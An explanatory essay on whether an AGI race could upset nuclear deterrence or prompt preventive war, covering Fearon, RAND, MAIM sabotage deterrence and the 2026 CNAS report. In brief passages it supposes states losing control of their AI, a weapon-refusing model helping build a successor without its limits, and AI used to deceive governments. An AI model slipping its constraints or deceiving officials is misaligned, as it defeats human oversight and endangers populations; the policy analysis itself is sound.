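In his 2025 essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence would survive even if AI gave one state an enormous economic or conventional military advantage. Nuclear weapons changed international politics because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than a tenth of the population of the United States, yet its weapons make it very hard to invade. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis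 between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side willing to run the greater risk can win.

The leader could escape this condition only with a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence. Aschenbrenner thought AI could provide such an advantage. In passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, he expected better sensors and targeting to improve missile defence, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. Others suggest that AI could find hidden submarines or disable the systems that control nuclear forces.

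Fearon has an answer to each of these:

- **Submarines.** The attacker would have to find and destroy several submarines at once, along with mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. The defender could add decoys or, if the oceans became transparent, move its submarines to large inland lakes.
- **Missile defence.** An enemy could use decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably. It could also do without missiles and smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country.
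- **Command systems.** States can isolate these systems from outside networks and protect messages with random codes printed on paper. Even a successful cyberattack would probably disable them only for a time, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons.

He concedes that he has no good answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders or the people who run its nuclear forces, though he considers highly effective mind control fanciful.

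Fearon's argument is strongest against the idea of a planned attack, since a government would have to risk its own cities on an untested system. It is less reassuring about the period before a rival adapts, which is when a leader with a temporary advantage would be acting. He accepts that AGI could improve the odds of a first strike against nuclear forces as they are now deployed, and that the arms racing needed to restore deterrence could bring dangers of its own.

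Deterrence also leaves room for smaller conflicts. Fearon thinks AI could help a state defeat a non-nuclear opponent or seize territory that a nuclear power does not consider vital. China might, for example, use better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A state that could find every intrusion in its own networks while disabling its enemy's communications might gain a large conventional advantage for a while. However, because attackers have to cross open ground under increasingly accurate fire, he would expect AGI held by several states to favour defence, which would make windows smaller.

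The political scientist Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that even a perfect intelligence would win easily. Armies avoid being predictable, so the best plan can still fail. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on a gamble that quicker French and British generals could have defeated. An AI might find the way through a well-prepared defence that involves the fewest losses, but those losses would still be heavy. In Ukraine, each new use of drones has led to countermeasures, from jamming to simple nets. A military that relied on AI would also have to keep replacing its losses. Winning battles does not guarantee political control either, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq.

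The greatest obstacle to exploiting a short lead may be time. Fearon points out that even a brilliant weapon design still requires factories, training and thousands of decisions within organisations. If a new weapon takes years to deploy and the laggard is three months behind, the laggard will have equally good models long before the leader has the weapon in large numbers. The lead would then be worth little, unless AI also made production much faster, as Aschenbrenner expected. Cyberattacks are the clearest exception because they need no new factories, and cybersecurity is also where Epoch AI found the longer gap.

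Weisiger concludes that competition over military AI will not be destabilising unless leaders believe exaggerated claims about it. That exception is large, because Van Evera finds that leaders often act on imaginary windows.

### Demonstrating restraint

A leader that does not intend to use its advantage still has to convince its rivals of that. Patell and Guest propose that the United States try to do so by showing restraint. It would commit not to threaten other states' survival, even if AI gave it the power to "trample" them.

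In their model, the leader may be restrained or aggressive, and its rival cannot tell which. An aggressive leader gains V by exploiting its advantage but incurs a penalty m for breaking its promise not to do so. It keeps the promise only if m is at least as large as V. Breaking a public promise carries some penalty because it damages a government's reputation. But V could be enormous, voters might not punish a government for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other states would have little leverage over a country that dominated them.

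The leader cannot reassure a rival by making sacrifices in advance that are the same whatever it does later. An aggressive leader would make them too, to avoid a preventive attack, and would then exploit its advantage anyway. Intentions can also change. Even if a rival believes the current American government, it has to consider the next one, and what either might want once it had overwhelming power.

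Patell and Guest therefore suggest that the United States combine several measures. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how its AI systems should behave, appoint officials with a record of restraint, and give Congress more say over first strikes and covert action. Some of these steps could backfire. New rules for AI-designed weapons, for instance, might lead a rival to think such weapons were coming soon.

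A more speculative idea is to keep a large number of American AI chips in another country. The United States could use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Unlike a loss of reputation, this penalty would not depend on public opinion. But the chips might be worth little to a country that AI had made vastly richer, and an aggressive leader might take them back by force. The paper also considers weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Rivals would have to be sure that nobody could trick or alter these weapons, and that the United States did not also have a large arsenal of ordinary ones.

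The strongest reassurance would be AI that cannot or will not help dominate other states. Developers do not yet know how to make models reliably refuse to give such help, and a rival would have to check the models it knew about and also find out whether there were secret ones. Even a model that refused to design weapons might produce ordinary research with military uses, or help build a successor without the same limits.

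The task is easier if the rival is unsure how much danger it faces. It may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use it to trample others. In the model, the rival attacks only if its estimate of the chance of being trampled exceeds the harm from war divided by the harm from being trampled. Suppose this ratio is 0.25 and the rival puts the first two chances at 0.9 each. If it puts the chance that the United States would trample others at 0.5, the combined chance is about 0.41 and it attacks. If American restraint lowers that 0.5 to 0.3, the combined chance falls to about 0.24 and it does not attack, so even an imperfect promise of restraint could prevent a war.

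A temporary lead helps too, because the leader's promise has to hold only until the rival catches up. But a leader that expects to lose its lead has its own window of opportunity, so it would have the strongest reason to break the promise in the months when its rival most needed it.

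## When a laggard considers preventive action

A laggard that does not trust the leader's promises may consider attacking before the leader's advantage becomes decisive. Burdette and Demelash, of the research organisation RAND, have studied when a government might do so. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables on which they think the risk depends:

- the shift in power that leaders expect
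- how well different kinds of preventive action would work
- what each kind would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as a war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger

Levy had listed similar conditions for preventive war in general, and Burdette and Demelash cite both his work and Fearon's 1995 article. Applying the variables to AGI, they conclude that the risk of preventive war is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last. If AGI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a lagging state has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

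*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the later version of the working paper, still describes war as unlikely in absolute terms. It also describes a state as more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. One likely reason is that a state with AGI already knows what the technology can do, whereas a laggard has to act on a forecast.

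### From fear to attack

Before attacking, a laggard has to believe that the leader is close to a breakthrough and that the breakthrough would leave the laggard at the leader's mercy. It also has to believe that an attack would stop or delay the leader, and that the laggard could withstand the consequences.

It is hard to tell how close a rival is. Oscar Delaney points out in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* that satellites can show a rival's weapons and roughly how much computing power it has, but not which algorithms it uses. Outsiders will know even less if companies keep their best models private for longer. Spies can supply some of the missing information. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that American projects probably lack the security to stop China from following their technical progress.

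Good intelligence matters only if leaders take superintelligence seriously. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction because they have no experience of it. According to IAPS, influential people in China are more inclined than their American counterparts to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. Such doubts make an early attack less likely, but they may not last. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as already proclaiming, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A government that changed its mind late would be further behind and have less time to try anything short of force.

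The breakthrough would also have to give the leader power over other states. Delaney thinks a state that developed superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain a decisive strategic advantage, so he thinks Fearon's commitment problem could lead to war. Rivals would have little objection to superintelligence if its owner could bind itself to share the gains and leave them alone.

One reader of Delaney's essay put the chance of a decisive advantage below 10 per cent, because it would be hard to rule out nuclear retaliation even with superintelligence. Another expected rival governments to see AI mainly as a harmless commercial product with slowly growing military uses.

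The choice between Delaney's figure and the first reader's makes a large difference. Suppose a laggard sees a 0.5 chance that the leader will soon reach superintelligence and a 0.5 chance that an attack would prevent it. Suppose also that the leader would use any decisive advantage to dominate the laggard. If the chance of such an advantage is 0.5, an attack has a 0.125 chance (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) of saving the laggard from domination. A government that thought nuclear war as bad as domination should attack only if it believed the chance of causing a nuclear war was below about 0.125. If the chance of a decisive advantage is 0.1, the limit falls to 0.025.

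An attack's success is also doubtful. Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI programme. Bombing data centres would destroy buildings and chips, but not copies of the models stored elsewhere or their developers' knowledge. However, a delay might be enough. If the leader is three months ahead and an attack sets it back by six, the laggard takes the lead, unless the leader retaliates against the laggard's data centres, which it would have strong reason to do.

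The strongest reason to doubt that a laggard would attack is that it could mean war with a nuclear-armed rival. Iran did bomb Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, so at least one government already treats such buildings as targets. But China and the United States, unlike the Emirates and Bahrain, have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless.

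They nevertheless think that a government might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. They think this is especially likely if the rival's AI is visibly improving itself very quickly. But the crisis is better evidence that a laggard would use coercion than that it would start a preventive war. In 1962 the American government had photographs of the missiles it feared, and it still chose a naval quarantine over an air strike. A laggard in AI would have less evidence and might likewise begin with threats and pressure.

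Such pressure could be most dangerous where the two countries already have a dispute. Taiwan makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. A government unwilling to start a war over a data centre might still take greater risks over Taiwan if it thought its position in AI was at stake.

### Deterrence by sabotage

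Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang hope that the threat of preventive action can keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they describe a deterrence regime called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state racing for superintelligence endangers other states because it can threaten their survival if it succeeds, and puts everyone at risk if it loses control of its AI.

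Its rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project, by secretly degrading a model's training or physically damaging the equipment. If every state expects this response, none should make an open bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the world is already approaching this condition. To keep it stable, they want states to build data centres far from cities, let rivals see some of what happens inside them, and make clear in advance how they would escalate.

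MAIM works only if rivals can detect a dangerous project and stop it in time. If they can, a laggard has less to fear from waiting, because it can still act when the danger becomes clear. If it begins to doubt that it can, perhaps because the leader is moving work to secret or better protected sites, it has a reason to attack sooner. MAIM is more demanding than nuclear deterrence because a state has to act on a judgement about what a rival's research will lead to, rather than threaten to retaliate for an attack that has already happened.

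Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticise the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Mazarr sums up their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They do not find the threat credible, because neither China nor the United States could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also doubt that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. Finally, they do not expect the threat to stop AI progress, because a state that thought it could reach superintelligence before being attacked would have reason to hurry.

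Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have since replied to critics of MAIM. The proposal is easier to defend if the threat is mainly covert sabotage, which does not require a state to hit hundreds of targets. Its supporters can also point to the weak security of American projects, which IAPS expects China to exploit. But even a spy who reports accurately on a rival's research cannot tell a government when that research has become intolerable. If AI takes over the research gradually, there may be no single event that justifies an attack.

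### The United States as the laggard

The United States currently leads, but American strategists have also considered what it should do if China got ahead. Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration national security official, takes up the question in *Superpowers and AGI*, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published in August 2026. He assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists. He thinks AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because a state would still have to turn technical ability into wealth, power and influence, which might not always be feasible.

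Stokes recommends that the American government track progress towards AGI and open diplomatic channels on AI with allies and with China. He also recommends a simulated crisis in which officials would work out when and how they might try to keep China from reaching AGI. He wants the United States to be ready to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets there first.

The press concentrated on military strikes, which are not among the report's recommendations. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), an article by the Chinese outlet Guancha carried by China.com, drew on the *South China Morning Post*. It listed the measures Stokes discussed as diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and "kinetic" action, including strikes on the data centres that train and run Chinese AGI, possibly before China had developed it. At an online event in early September, Stokes said that the Department of Defense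 and the National Security Agency should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such steps.

Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes as writing that cyberattacks on AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". But Stokes calls military strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. Stokes asked the government to consider strikes and to prepare for the decision, which the headline of Collins (2026), *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, turns into a call for an attack.

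William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a non-profit in Washington, warned that strikes on data centres could start a war between two nuclear powers. He called it the height of recklessness to hit them because of how China might one day use them. Stokes's own argument also weakens the case for strikes, because if China needed years to turn AGI into power, the United States would have time to copy the technology or develop its own.

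Guancha acknowledged that a think tank's report is not American policy, but argued that open discussion of such attacks damages relations and that competition in technology is no reason for war. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the state-run *Global Times*, wrote in *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标* (2026) that China should treat a strike on its data centres as a declaration of war. He said it should retaliate against American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific region, and against targets in the United States. He also urged China to build up to more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible.

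Hu does not speak for the Chinese government, and he said he wanted to deter a war. But he interpreted Stokes's views much as Van Evera might. Hu argued that as America's technological and economic lead shrinks, those determined to preserve its dominance will rely on military force as a last resort. He thought the United States might risk an attack if it expected China not to retaliate. Discussion of a hypothetical window quickly led to demands for a larger nuclear arsenal. If China followed his advice, American officials would have a more immediate shift in power to worry about.

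### Reducing the pressure

Van Evera's account of windows suggests that states can make preventive action less tempting by making shifts in power smaller, making their capabilities more transparent, lowering the expectation of war or strengthening defence. Proposals for AI draw on all four methods, but a measure that helps in one way can do harm in another.

Mazarr favours mutual restraint, along with assurance and resilience. If both countries held back from the most destabilising work, neither would have to fear falling behind suddenly. If only the leader held back, the laggard's window of vulnerability would shrink, but the leader would lose its advantage sooner. Mutual restraint avoids this problem only if each side can check what the other is doing. Otherwise it faces Fearon's commitment problem.

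Delaney suggests that if AI makes better lie detection possible, it could help leaders prove that they intend to keep an agreement, though not that their successors will keep it.

Transparency could dispel imaginary windows, but it could also make an attack more likely. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so governments may disagree about who is ahead. Better information could calm a laggard that wrongly believed a rival was on the verge of superintelligence. But Delaney warns that it could also alarm one that had not realised how far behind it was. A government that thought it was three months behind and learned that the gap was a year would have more reason to attack, unless it also learned that the leader could not use its lead. Openness about where the most important work takes place would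 also help an attacker choose its targets.

Governments could limit this danger by first sharing evidence about safety measures or about the limits on what an AI system may do. This can reassure a rival without showing it exactly how far it is falling behind. MAIM, however, requires more sensitive information about how close a project is to a breakthrough.

Diplomacy can lower the expectation of war even if it does not change the balance of power. According to CNAS, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. In early September, Yam News's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the two governments were preparing their first formal talks on AI safety for the middle of that month, with AI-driven cyberattacks among the planned subjects. Stokes expected that, at best, both sides would find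 the leaders' own meeting later in September constructive.

A working channel could be especially useful after a false alarm. Rendall and colleagues warn that third parties could use AI to deceive governments on a large scale, and that secret cyberattacks could lead a state to misjudge its own strength. If rivals regard sabotage as normal, an accidental failure in a large training run may look like an attack. Officials who already talk to each other have a better chance of finding out what happened before either side retaliates. Yet an exercise to practise stopping China's AGI programme, which Stokes recommends alongside talks, could convince Beijing that Washington is preparing for war.

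Stronger defence avoids some of these problems because it requires less trust. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is inspired by the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and it does not depend on winning the race to AGI or slowing it down. A state that could survive a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to attack to prevent it.

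Burdette and Demelash also favour resilience. If AGI depends on very large data centres, they recommend spreading the work over several protected sites so that destroying a few would not stop it. This makes preventive action more expensive and less likely to succeed. It also removes the vulnerability that MAIM depends on, so the United States cannot fully pursue both strategies. A laggard that had counted on sabotage as its last resort would become less secure as the leader's defences improved, unless it could protect itself against the leader's AI.

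The transition to protected sites could also be dangerous, because governments and companies need time to build them and a rival can watch the construction. If a laggard believes it can stop the leader's programme this year but not next year, the construction gives it a window of opportunity. Frelinger and Mueller's other measure, countering AI-enabled weapons, could reduce this danger if both countries adopted it, because the laggard would then have less to fear once the sites were complete.
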